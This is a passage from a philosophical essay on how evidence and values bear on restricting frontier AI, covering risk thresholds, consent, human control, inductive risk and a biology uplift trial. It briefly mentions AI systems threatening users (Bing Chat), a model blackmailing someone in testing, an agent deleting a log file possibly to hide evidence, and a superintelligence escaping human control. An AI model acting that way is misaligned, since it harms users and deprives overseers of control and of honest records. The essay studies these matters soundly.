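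In his second model, people take a single gamble when they adopt AI, and he calculates the largest risk worth taking. That risk is the decision threshold for a ban that removes all of the danger. Under the ban, people give up the difference between life with successful AI and life without it. If they adopt AI and the gamble fails, they lose everything they would have had if the AI had worked.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
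|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

"Longer lives" means that AI halves the death rate, so people live 200 years on average instead of 100. This makes a large difference when γ is 2 or 3, because extra money soon adds little to well-being, while extra years of life keep adding to it. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and has γ at 2 should refuse the AI if it only makes people rich, but accept it if it also doubles their lifespans. A medical forecast can therefore change the decision as much as a discovery about misalignment. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% should accept the AI in every cell of the table.

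It isn't obvious whether γ is an empirical fact or a value judgment. Economists can estimate how individuals trade money against risk from their behavior, and Jones notes that a large literature concentrates on estimates of γ above 1. But a government that uses such an estimate to decide whether to risk everyone's life also assumes that it should treat that risk as individuals treat their own, and observing individuals' behavior cannot justify that assumption.

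In Jones's model, people who care more about the future are more cautious if AI only brings wealth, but less cautious if it also lengthens lives. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the largest risk worth taking for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ at 2. If AI also doubles lifespans, that risk rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because the model now gives nearly full weight to the many future people who would live twice as long.

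That last figure depends heavily on the model's assumption that the choice is now or never. In the model, people who refuse AI never get the longer lives. In reality, they might build it 30 years later, when it was safer, and their descendants would lose very little from the delay. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while the risk can still fall. He also says he treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people would find extinction worse, which would lower the thresholds.

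### When to launch

Bostrom allows for delay. His 97% threshold comes from the same formula as the others, since people would lose 1,360 years of life under a permanent ban and 1,400 in a catastrophe. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 they have left, the threshold would be 20 divided by 60, or 33%.

In his models of how long to wait, about 2.5% of people die each year. Suppose the risk is 50% and each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Waiting a year makes the launch five percentage points safer. Half of the 2.5% who die that year would have died in the launch anyway, so the net loss is about 1.25 points and waiting is better. At a risk of 5%, waiting a year gains half a point and loses more than two, so launching is better. The gain and the loss are equal at a risk of about 19%. Reducing the risk from 50% to that level takes a little over nine years,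 which is close to the length of the pause the Berkeley team studied.

The answer sometimes depends heavily on values. The table shows Bostrom's best waiting time when the risk starts at 50%, for slow and fast safety research. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption about values | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | Research removes 50% of the risk a year |
|---|---|---|
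| Every year of life counts equally | Launch at once | 3.9 years |
| Discount later years by 3% a year | 29.1 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | Launch at once | 3.2 years |
| Extra years matter less to those who already have many | 4.4 years | 3.6 years |

If safety research is slow, people who agree on all the facts about the risk can still disagree about whether to launch today or in 29 years. If it is fast, they should all wait between three and four years. Whether life after the launch would be twice as good is partly a forecast, but how to compare the two lives is a value judgment. So evidence about the speed of safety research could make some value disputes irrelevant even if we learned nothing about the present risk. This holds only among people who share the paper's focus on those now alive. Someone who also counted future generations could want to keep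 waiting for much smaller improvements in safety.

People's thresholds can also differ because their circumstances differ. Both Jones and Bostrom conclude that the poor should accept more risk than the rich, because the poor have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom says the same of the old and the sick, who may not live to see a later launch. If a government gives extra weight to whoever is worst off, as some moral theories require, it should launch sooner.

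He also considers the view that a life is full at about 70, so later years add little. Anyone who believes this should want a much longer delay, since the young could lose their normal lifespan and nobody would gain much from living to 1,400. He rejects this view, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but someone who thinks governments should put the young first could accept the finding and keep the view.

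### What the critics say

Haggstrom objects that most people have preferences that a count of healthy life-years leaves out, including concern for generations not yet born. He thinks that if you asked an average person what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept to live to 1,000, they would reject 95%, 20% and even 1%. He has no survey to support this, and people's answers would probably depend on how the question was worded. Bostrom accepts that people may care about future generations, but he deliberately leaves those preferences out to examine one way of valuing outcomes at a time. Leaving them out favours an early launch. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* likewise finds that selfish actors should take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

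Other critics have pointed out that the paper never estimates how likely medicine is to cure ageing without superintelligence. Such a cure would make waiting much less harmful. Bostrom himself says that if we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching. This disagreement is about biology, so research on ageing could help to resolve it.

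### Would a utilitarian delay AI?

Utilitarians want to maximise total wellbeing, and many of them think the case for delay is easy, because counting future generations makes L enormous.

One objection is that this argument works for an asteroid but not for AI. An asteroid would leave nothing behind, whereas an AI that killed us might build its own civilisation of minds whose wellbeing counts as much as ours. The loss would then be the eight billion people alive now, which is terrible but not large enough to outweigh everything else. Delaying AI would also deprive those same people of cures. On this view, people who still want a long delay must be giving special weight to the human species, which isn't a utilitarian idea.

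The objection is right that the usual argument leaves out a step. It is weaker as an argument against delay, because it assumes that AI minds would be conscious and would fare about as well as humans would have. If there is an even chance that they would feel nothing, half of the expected loss remains, which is still enormous. A utilitarian could answer that AI minds might equally be much happier than we are, which would make up for the chance that they feel nothing. Nobody has good evidence either way. Many people would also say that they care about humanity in particular and see nothing wrong with that. This is a value premise like any other, and it gives them a lower threshold.

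Another reply doesn't depend on future generations. Suppose a delay is justified only if it produces a net gain in years of life for people alive today, which is a demanding standard. According to Bostrom's figures, someone who thinks the risk is 99% and that safety research removes 1% of it a year should still wait more than 35 years, or 97 years with a 3% discount rate. Pessimists such as those at MIRI can therefore defend a very long delay on the same values that lead others to launch at once.

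### When evidence is enough

Evidence about risk can justify a decision without settling the value dispute if every credible estimate of the risk, p, falls on the same side of every threshold that the parties defend. Suppose their thresholds for some restriction range from 3.3% to 33%. They should all support it if every credible estimate is above 33%, and all oppose it if every credible estimate is below 3.3%, even if they disagree about the exact risk. If the estimates run from 0.12% to 20%, someone with a threshold of 3.3% can't tell whether the risk is above or below it. This assumes that people can give a credible range, which some of them deny.

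The condition has to be applied to one proposal at a time. A restriction that caused a loss of 0.01 and removed 30% of the risk would meet it on today's estimates if nobody's values raised the threshold above 0.12%. A permanent ban would not meet it, because someone who used Bostrom's simplest model would accept the ban only if the risk were above 97%, while someone who gave great weight to future generations might accept it at a small fraction of 1%.

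New evidence can also change the thresholds. Suppose a pause seems to cost 10 and remove 30% of the risk, which puts its threshold at 33%. Trials of chip inspections then show that a better version would cost 1 and remove 60%, so the threshold falls to 1.7%. Someone who puts the risk at 20% should now support this version, though their values and their estimate of the risk haven't changed.

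## Consent, liberty and human control

Calculating a decision threshold means adding up a restriction's good and bad effects on everyone. Many arguments about frontier AI don't depend on that total. Some people think that companies may not risk other people's lives without their consent, or that governments may not spy on everyone, even if the benefits would outweigh the harms.

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Hansson (2004) gives an example in which minimising expected deaths conflicts with respecting a person's rights. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory. Someone can either send in the only competent repairman, who will then have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas outdoors, giving each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Releasing the gas would kill ten people on average, so sending the repairman would cause fewer expected deaths. Hansson thinks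 a rational person could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

### The argument from consent

An advocate of restriction can argue from consent as follows:

1. Nobody may expose other people to a grave risk without their agreement.
2. A few companies are exposing everyone to a grave risk by developing frontier AI.
3. Most people have not agreed to this.

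Therefore, the companies may not continue.

Evidence of risk bears only on whether the risk from frontier AI is grave, not on whether people have agreed to it. It is hard to deny that they have not agreed. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI, complains that nobody developing these systems has been asking humanity "if this is OK".

The argument also shows that Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery leaves out consent. A surgeon who knows that an operation is a good bet for her patient still needs his permission. Similarly, Steigleder (2012) argues in *Risk and Rights* that it might be rational for a man to accept a job involving dangerous chemicals if he would otherwise be unemployed, but that this does not entitle his employer to expose him to them, especially if she could easily make the work safer. So even if Bostrom's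 model showed that AI was a good bet for each of us, it would not show that a company may take that risk for us without our consent.

### Why we let each other drive

The usual objection is that ordinary life would be impossible if every risk needed consent. When I drive through your town, I slightly raise your chance of dying in an accident, and I don't ask you first.

It is hard to see how believers in rights could justify saying that your right applies only above a certain probability of harm. They recognise no minimum amount of harm, since, as Robert Nozick pointed out in 1974, they usually think that stealing even a pin violates its owner's rights. If we insist on actual consent instead, you can veto my driving and I can veto your coal fire, and we end up in what Hansson calls "a society of stalemates".

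Other philosophers ask what people *would* accept. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. He compared objections one person at a time, so small benefits to many people could not together outweigh a grave loss to one. He also did not discount a harm for being unlikely; its probability affected only how much care people had to take. Elizabeth Ashford objected in 2003 that this seems to rule out air travel, because a person killed on the ground by a falling aeroplane loses far more than any passenger gains by flying. Johann Frick replied in 2015 that we should compare people's prospects before anyone knows who will be unlucky. Almost everyone then has reason to accept air travel. But this approach gives unlikely harms less weight, and a company could use the same reasoning to defend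 a small risk of extinction.

Hansson's own solution is that each person has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right is overridden if the risk is part of an equitable social system that works to her advantage. For example, I may put you at some risk by driving past your house because you may do the same to me. He requires the system to be equitable because a society could otherwise give all its dangerous jobs to a lower class who were barely better off than they would be outside it.

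Frontier AI doesn't fit this well, since hardly anybody can train a frontier model and impose the same risk in return. *The Perpetual Technological Cage*, an essay by a signatory of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, objects that without a global consensus everyone will share the risks but not the benefits. The companies could try to meet Hansson's condition by sharing the gains. But suppose a woman doesn't want to live to 1,400, and Bostrom's model implies that the gamble is good for her anyway. Either she decides what is to her advantage, which gives her and everybody else a veto again, or someone else decides and her consent no longer matters.

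Steigleder instead argues that drivers may impose risk on others because they can control it by taking care, and because a general ban would restrict their freedom too much. He does not extend this permission to risks that nobody can control, or to risks that look controllable but could harm a great many people. He thinks imposing those risks requires a special justification, for example that the people affected agree to them, that somebody's more fundamental rights take priority in an emergency, or that running the risk is the only way to prevent a greater one.

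I think this is the best reply to the driving objection, because it replaces the claim that every risk needs consent with a narrower claim about catastrophic risks. The companies could still answer it. When Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, he is in effect claiming that running the risk prevents a greater one. Whether that justifies Anthropic in running the risk depends on whether a verified international pause could prevent the greater risk instead. Evidence about inspections and chip factories is directly relevant to that question.

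### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its signatories include Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. According to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), they want the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be built safely and kept controllable, and until its development has "strong public buy-in".

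Of the conditions for lifting the prohibition, only scientific consensus depends on evidence about risk, and even then scientists would need some view about how safe is safe enough. If they all agreed that superintelligence would be safe but the public still didn't want it, the prohibition would stay, and no further safety test could end it. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reprints the preamble, which lists reasons the public might have, including economic obsolescence and losses of freedom, dignity and control. All of these could happen without anybody dying.

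The signatories ask governments not to lift the ban before both conditions are met, so someone could sign and still want to keep the ban after they are met. They do not say which public has to agree or how large a majority would be "strong". Public buy-in requires less than everyone's consent, because any majority would leave a minority who had not agreed to the risk.

Some of the campaign's supporters mention only the condition about safety. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes the Statement as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which leaves out public buy-in. In the Institute's own poll, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. That is good evidence that people support the scientific condition, but not that they also want a public veto. The Institute's president,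 Max Tegmark, went further and said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to be relying on the finding that only 5% support the status quo of unregulated development, but somebody could want regulation and still want America to develop superintelligence first.

### Losing control of an AI that means well

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the essay that Altman and Brockman published on 30 November 2026, contains an argument that better alignment would not answer. It has two main premises:

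1. People ought to remain in control of their own future.
2. People may be unable to control an AI vastly beyond their understanding, even if it is perfectly aligned.

Therefore, there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

A six-year-old with devoted parents is not in control of her life, even if they want what is best for her and nearly always know what it is. More proof of their devotion would not change that. Similarly, a test of alignment can show that an AI's aims match ours without showing that we could overrule it. Business Standard describes the worry as being about decisions that people would find hard to understand or challenge.

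One objection is that a perfectly aligned AI would leave decisions to people because it would want them to stay in control. But they would then be in control only by its permission, like a six-year-old whose parents let her choose the restaurant. Another objection is that people often control what they do not understand. An energy minister who knows no physics can still close a nuclear power station. The minister, however, can ask other physicists to check what the station's physicists tell him. Whether people could use weaker AIs to check a superintelligence in this way is an empirical question, so evidence could undermine the second premise, but only if it were evidence about control.

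It isn't clear whether Altman and Brockman value control for its own sake or as protection against harm. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, which suggests the former. But they would also let the limits rise as confidence in alignment techniques grows, which makes more sense if control is partly a safeguard. Altman's accompanying post, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), separates the two issues better. He expects monitoring and alignment to limit progress for now, but says that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people "we are comfortable with AI becoming", which a laboratory cannot determine by testing the model.

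*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) also concludes that alignment alone cannot resolve whether to build artificial general intelligence, but for a different reason. It argues that general intelligence may carry risks of its own, however well engineers implement it. Evidence that those risks were absent would answer this concern, but it would not satisfy someone who values control for its own sake.

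### Inquiry, cures and surveillance

Opponents of restriction can also appeal to freedom of inquiry, an argument that does not depend on total harms and benefits. Training a model is a way to find out what is possible, and people in free societies do not normally need the state's permission to do that. This is a strong reason to protect theories, papers and arguments, but a weaker reason to protect a training run, because a training run is an act that may affect other people. Virologists have freedom of inquiry too, but few people think it entitles them to grow smallpox at home. A rule against publishing better algorithms would restrict inquiry directly, while a rule against making training chips would leave most research unaffected.

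Another argument is that sick people have a claim to faster cures. Guests on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed the cancer cures that would be lost to an eighteen-month pause. One can weigh that loss against the benefits of a pause, but a patient can also object on her own behalf that the government is stopping other people from saving her life. This is a more serious complaint than saying the government has failed to help her, because she asks only that it not interfere.

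Steigleder is inclined to think that a father driving his badly injured child to hospital may break the speed limit only as far as he can control the extra danger to others. By the same standard, the patient may accept an experimental drug for herself but not a risk of extinction for her neighbours. It is also unclear how much the biggest training runs would help her, since a pause like Hendrycks's would spare narrow systems such as AlphaFold. Constantin reports Hendrycks as saying that the frontier companies other than Google have few people working on healthcare, and that some have one or none. This weakens the argument more when the companies make it than when the patient does, because a general model could help medical researchers elsewhere.

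Hodak's objection that a training ban would need "an exhaustive surveillance state" combines a value, that people have a right not to live under constant surveillance, with a forecast, that nobody could enforce a ban without it. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Altman and Brockman wrote with Ilya Sutskever, similarly forecasts that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work.

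For now the forecast looks too pessimistic. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips, so inspectors could watch factories and data centres rather than everybody's laptop. But the three men also observed that the cost of building superintelligence falls every year. If a dangerous model eventually needed only a roomful of ordinary computers, inspectors would have to search far more places. Hodak's objection is therefore stronger against a permanent ban than against a ten-year pause.

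### If the risk were nil, or one in two

We can test how far these arguments depend on evidence of risk by imagining first that everyone knew the chance of existential catastrophe was zero, and then that everyone knew it was one in two.

| Argument | Risk is nil | Risk is one in two |
|---|---|---|
| Companies need consent to impose a grave risk | Fails | Much stronger |
| Superintelligence needs public buy-in | Unchanged | Unchanged |
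| People must stay in control | Unchanged | Unchanged, but hardly needed |
| Freedom of inquiry | Much stronger | Protects ideas, not training runs |
| The sick have a claim to faster cures | Much stronger | Gives way |
| Mass surveillance is wrong | Unchanged | Gives way in part |

If AI posed no risk, the argument for restricting it to preserve human control would be stronger than the argument from consent. An AI that posed no danger of extinction might still run the world without us, even if it treated us kindly. Someone could also complain that companies were transforming her life without asking, but the inventors of the railway did not ask either, and few people think they needed everyone's consent.

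The strength of the patient's claim depends heavily on how likely the AI is to kill everybody. Suppose that she will die without advanced AI, and that the AI will cure her unless it kills everybody. At a risk of 10%, developing it gives her a 90% chance of living and her healthy neighbour a 10% chance of dying. If we compare their prospects, as Frick does, her claim is much stronger than his. At a risk of 50%, she gains a 50% chance of living and he takes on a 50% chance of dying. If he is younger, he also has more years to lose than she has to gain. She still has every reason to want the AI, but it is hard to see how she could have a right to it.

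An even chance of extinction would also weaken the right not to live under surveillance. Judith Thomson distinguished infringing a right from violating it. If I break into your cabin to save a freezing stranger, I infringe your property rights but do not violate them, because I am justified. A government that monitored every data centre, and perhaps many private computers, to avert extinction could claim the same justification. Steigleder accepts that precautions against a catastrophe may have to err on the side of being too forceful, unless they carry a catastrophic risk themselves. Someone who shares Belrose's fear of permanent tyranny would say that worldwide enforcement carries such a risk.

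A few rights might hold even in this case. The philosopher Alan Gewirth held that innocent people have an absolute right not to be the intended victims of a homicidal project. If he was right, it would be wrong for a government to murder researchers' families to frighten the researchers into stopping, whatever the probability of catastrophe. A strict utilitarian would disagree, and evidence about AI would not resolve that disagreement.

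Most of the other rights hold at one end of the probability range but not at the other, so each must give way at some probability in between. Nozick's difficulty then returns, because evidence can show which side of the line we are on but not where to draw it. The line resembles a decision threshold, except that a threshold rises whenever AI promises larger benefits to anyone. Someone who believes in a right to refuse a risk need not move her line when other people stand to gain more from the risk.

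### Who may decide

If everybody had a veto, healthy people could block the training run and patients could block the ban, so neither side could act. Somebody therefore has to decide without unanimous consent, and expertise in AI is not enough to give anyone that authority. Scientists are the right people to judge whether a system is controllable, but they have no special standing to decide how much control people should give up in exchange for cures.

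In 2023, OpenAI's Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that people around the world should decide the bounds of AI democratically, but admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. In a new essay, Altman and Brockman similarly write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. The essay doesn't offer a mechanism either, and its proposal that developers work together on common standards would leave much of the decision with the companies.

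An elected legislature is the most obvious alternative. It gives an equal say to voters who care most about cures and those who care most about survival, and the losers can try to win the next election. Opinion polls are a poor substitute. In September 2026, 64% of Americans said in an AP-NORC poll that AI was developing "too fast", as WPXI reported, but Congress can't infer from this whether they want a 60-day wait or a permanent ban. AI also came only 22nd of 39 issues in the pollster David Shor's ranking by importance to voters, which appears in Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*.

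Legislators may delegate the decision. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, includes an emergency power to shut systems down and makes an Under Secretary of Commerce responsible for enforcement. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, points out that if this official were not interested in enforcing the law, nobody else could, because the bill would also stop the states from doing so.

Courts, rather than legislatures, might decide part of the question. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the right to life gives states an international obligation to regulate AI. But patients have a right to life too, and the paper cites a UNESCO recommendation that encourages states to protect that right by using AI to improve health. A court would have to choose between two groups appealing to the same right.

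Even a fair vote in Congress would represent only about 4% of the people whom an existential catastrophe would kill, and none of the people not yet born. A treaty would represent more of them, though many of the governments that signed it would not be democratic. The losing side also could not always reverse the decision later. Congress could repeal a mistaken ban, though too late for patients who had died in the meantime, but it could not undo a decision to allow a system that killed everyone.

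## How much evidence is enough, and who must supply it

A legislature, official or court deciding whether to restrict frontier AI development will rely on scientists to say how dangerous frontier AI is. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can make such assessments without using any values of their own, leaving the value judgments to people with the authority to make them.

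### Why accepting a claim involves values

The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that deciding how much evidence is enough requires a moral judgment. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept one. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

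Rudner argued that a chemist should want very good evidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison, but an inspector can accept on weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had insisted on being that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever explicitly asked themselves how sure they needed to be. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". The consequences of such an error bear on how much evidence to demand.

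The doctors' formula puts this in numbers. If a is how bad a false alarm would be, and b how bad it would be to miss a real danger, officials should treat a model as dangerous when the probability that it is dangerous is above

a / (a + b)

Officials who insist on 95% certainty of danger before acting implicitly treat a false alarm as nineteen times as bad as a missed danger. That weighting is reasonable in a murder trial but strange for a possible catastrophe, unless responding to a false alarm would itself be ruinous.

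### Could scientists report only probabilities?

Richard Jeffrey, another American philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists should report how probable the evidence makes a hypothesis, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. This is attractive because one finding can serve many decisions. An estimate of how often a model helps with cyberattacks might matter both to a minister considering a ban and to an insurer setting a premium, and no single standard of proof would suit them both. If scientists report a probability, each can compare it with their own threshold.

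Rudner had already considered this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, and that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment. Saying that it is *probably* 10% raises the same problem, because that is another hypothesis the scientist has to accept. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that being 10% confident of something is different from accepting a claim about one's own confidence, just as a passenger can be nervous without accepting any hypothesis about nervousness.

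That seems right about a scientist's private beliefs, but advice to a government is different. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that Rudner's argument deserved criticism, then rebuilds his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly by distinguishing private from public decisions. A scientist making up her own mind can leave her uncertainty as vague as it really is, but an adviser has to write something that others will act on and decide whether it is accurate enough for them.

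The adviser's choice of figure matters little if the estimates range from 9% to 11%, but it could decide the policy if they range from the sceptical forecasters' 0.12% to the worried forecasters' 20%.

In 2013, the philosopher Gregor Betz defended value-free reporting in another way. He argued that scientists can hedge a claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it. They might say only that the evidence does not exclude a 10% risk from a model, rather than that the risk is 10% or that the model is safe. If a claim is weak enough, they no longer have to consider the consequences of being wrong, just as nobody has to consider them before saying that Paris is in France.

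This is probably the best defence of value-free reporting, and scientists could follow Betz's advice more often. But many hedged claims are true at once, and somebody has to choose which to put at the top of the summary.

### Judgments inside the laboratory

Both Jeffrey and Betz assume that scientists begin with evidence and then decide how to describe it. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas argues that value judgments come in earlier, when scientists choose methods and decide what to record as data.

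Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Researchers gave three groups of rats different doses and a fourth group none. After two years they killed the rats and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups of researchers re-examined the same slides and came to different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer.

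A pathologist who can't tell whether a slide from a dioxin study shows a tumour may be wrong either way. Missing too many tumours makes dioxin look safer than it is and leads to weak regulation, while seeing too many leads to needless regulation. Which error to avoid more carefully depends on how one values health and economic prosperity. The choice affected policy, since an industry-sponsored re-evaluation helped Maine weaken its water-quality standards. Reporting "just the data" would not have avoided the choice, because the data came from these uncertain judgments. People who test AI are in the same position. If an agent deletes a log file during a test, they have to decide whether to record it as an attempt to hide evidence or as clumsy tidying.

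Douglas claims that scientists need values to decide whether a description is accurate enough to use, but she still distinguishes evidence from values. She accepts Hume's rule that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is", and she doesn't think scientists may believe whatever would be pleasant.

One difficulty with her view is that people can apply the same caution twice. If pathologists count doubtful slides as tumours for fear of missing cancers, and a regulator then adds a safety margin for the same reason, nobody knows how cautious the final rule is. A legislator who cares more about prosperity than the pathologists do can't correct for their choice unless the pathologists say which way they leaned. Rudner thought such openness was part of objectivity. He wanted scientists to be precise about their value judgments, since refusing to think about those judgments would leave them to chance.

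### One trial, two headlines

Many people fear that AI could help a novice make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of this claim in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the largest public trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the models' usual misuse filters. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, both groups worked without human teachers on tasks that resemble the steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence.

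The study mainly measured whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far from statistically significant, so it is accurate to report that AI had no significant effect on novices' success.

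A much more worrying account of the trial is also true. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial could not measure AI's effect precisely. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by about two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. Given how few did, they calculate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

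A statistical model built after the trial combines the results of all five tasks and estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The two intervals have the same upper end by coincidence.) The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least a little. If the model's probability distribution is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is about one chance in eight that AI at least doubles the success rate.

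Hong and colleagues call the effect modest because the upper limit probably rules out anything larger than 2.6 times. Someone worried about engineered viruses can treat the same limit as a warning, because it doesn't rule out a doubling. More statistics won't show which of them is right. With a one-in-eight chance that AI doubles novices' success, a regulator should act as though it does if she thinks missing a real doubling would be more than seven times as bad as a false alarm, but not if she thinks it would be only twice as bad.

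Hedging doesn't remove this choice. "No significant effect" and "a more than doubled success rate is not excluded" are both cautious, accurate statements of the kind Betz recommends, but a minister who reads only the first will probably be less worried than one who reads only the second.

The researchers also had to make choices of the kind Douglas describes. Twenty-five people dropped out or missed too many sessions. If they count as failures, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, and the difference just misses significance at the usual 5% level. Excluding them raises the figures to 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference becomes significant. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook's remark that there was "nothing sacred" about such levels. After the study had ended, but before they knew who had used AI, Hong and colleagues also cut the amount of virus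 required for success to a fifth of the original figure. They could not have been favouring either group, but they still had to decide what counted as making a virus.

Some of the trial's other limits have little to do with values. Participants did not have to obtain their own materials or set up a laboratory, which probably made the tasks easier than a real project. But later models may help novices more, and people may get better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also only partly contradicts expert opinion. Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Both figures were much too high, but the ratio they implied, 2.25, is still inside the interval.

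### Evidence-based AI policy

The trial measured marginal risk, which is the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines. Some opponents of early regulation have asked for this kind of evidence. In 2024 Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understood the marginal risks. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, he said that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Seventeen academics led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford took a milder position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They wrote that if policymakers pursue highly committal policies, the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard".

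Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks, and that industries have used the demand for more evidence to delay regulation. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965, during the debate over tobacco, that "we should take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence." They set this beside Fred Singer's 1990 claim that the science of climate change was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time" and a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing a Californian AI bill. Without the names, it is hard to tell which debate each quotation comes from. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

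The comparison gives us a reason to be suspicious when a company asks for more evidence about its own product, but it does not show that the request is mistaken. People ask for evidence in much the same words whether the danger does not exist or they want to hide a real one. Researchers already had strong evidence by 1965 that tobacco was harmful, and the industry's fault was to deny it. Whether AI companies are in a similar position depends on how strong the present evidence is, and we can't judge that from the quotations.

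Casper and colleagues argue more convincingly that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure. It is much easier to test whether a model makes openly hostile remarks about a group of people than whether it associates them with worse jobs. Past success is also weak evidence that an unprecedented failure won't happen. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine times without disaster, which encouraged people to neglect safety warnings before its tenth launch.

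They also point to money and culture. Large technology companies employ or have funded most academic computer scientists, and five of *A Path*'s seventeen authors had undisclosed links to companies. Other researchers studied 100 influential machine-learning papers and found that the papers focused overwhelmingly on how well systems perform and rarely on users' rights or ethics.

Most of these biases would make AI look safer than it is, but some would make it look more dangerous. A researcher who gets a model to blackmail somebody will attract more attention than one who tries and fails, and some sceptics think companies exaggerate the power of their models to impress investors. Nor is a result necessarily wrong because industry helped to fund it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped to pay for the biology trial and had a representative on its advisory board, and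 the result was fairly favourable to those companies. But the researchers registered their main question in advance, and the people who judged the samples did not know who had used AI, so it would have been hard for a funder to influence the outcome. Bias is a reason to look for better evidence, but we can't work out from the bias alone how far to adjust our estimates, or always in which direction.

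Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. They propose using process rules to get better evidence, and list 15 that governments could adopt without first agreeing about which risks are real. For example, developers would have to register frontier models, report serious incidents and pay for independent risk assessments, and whistleblowers would have legal protection.

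Casper and colleagues concede that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not necessarily a decisive one. They think weak evidence is a reason to hurry with process rules, because these cost little and produce the evidence everybody says they want. This argument is persuasive for registration and incident reports, but less obviously so for independent assessments, which could be slow and expensive. A company might also fear that the findings would be used to justify harsher rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that if this happened, it would be because the findings had persuaded people.

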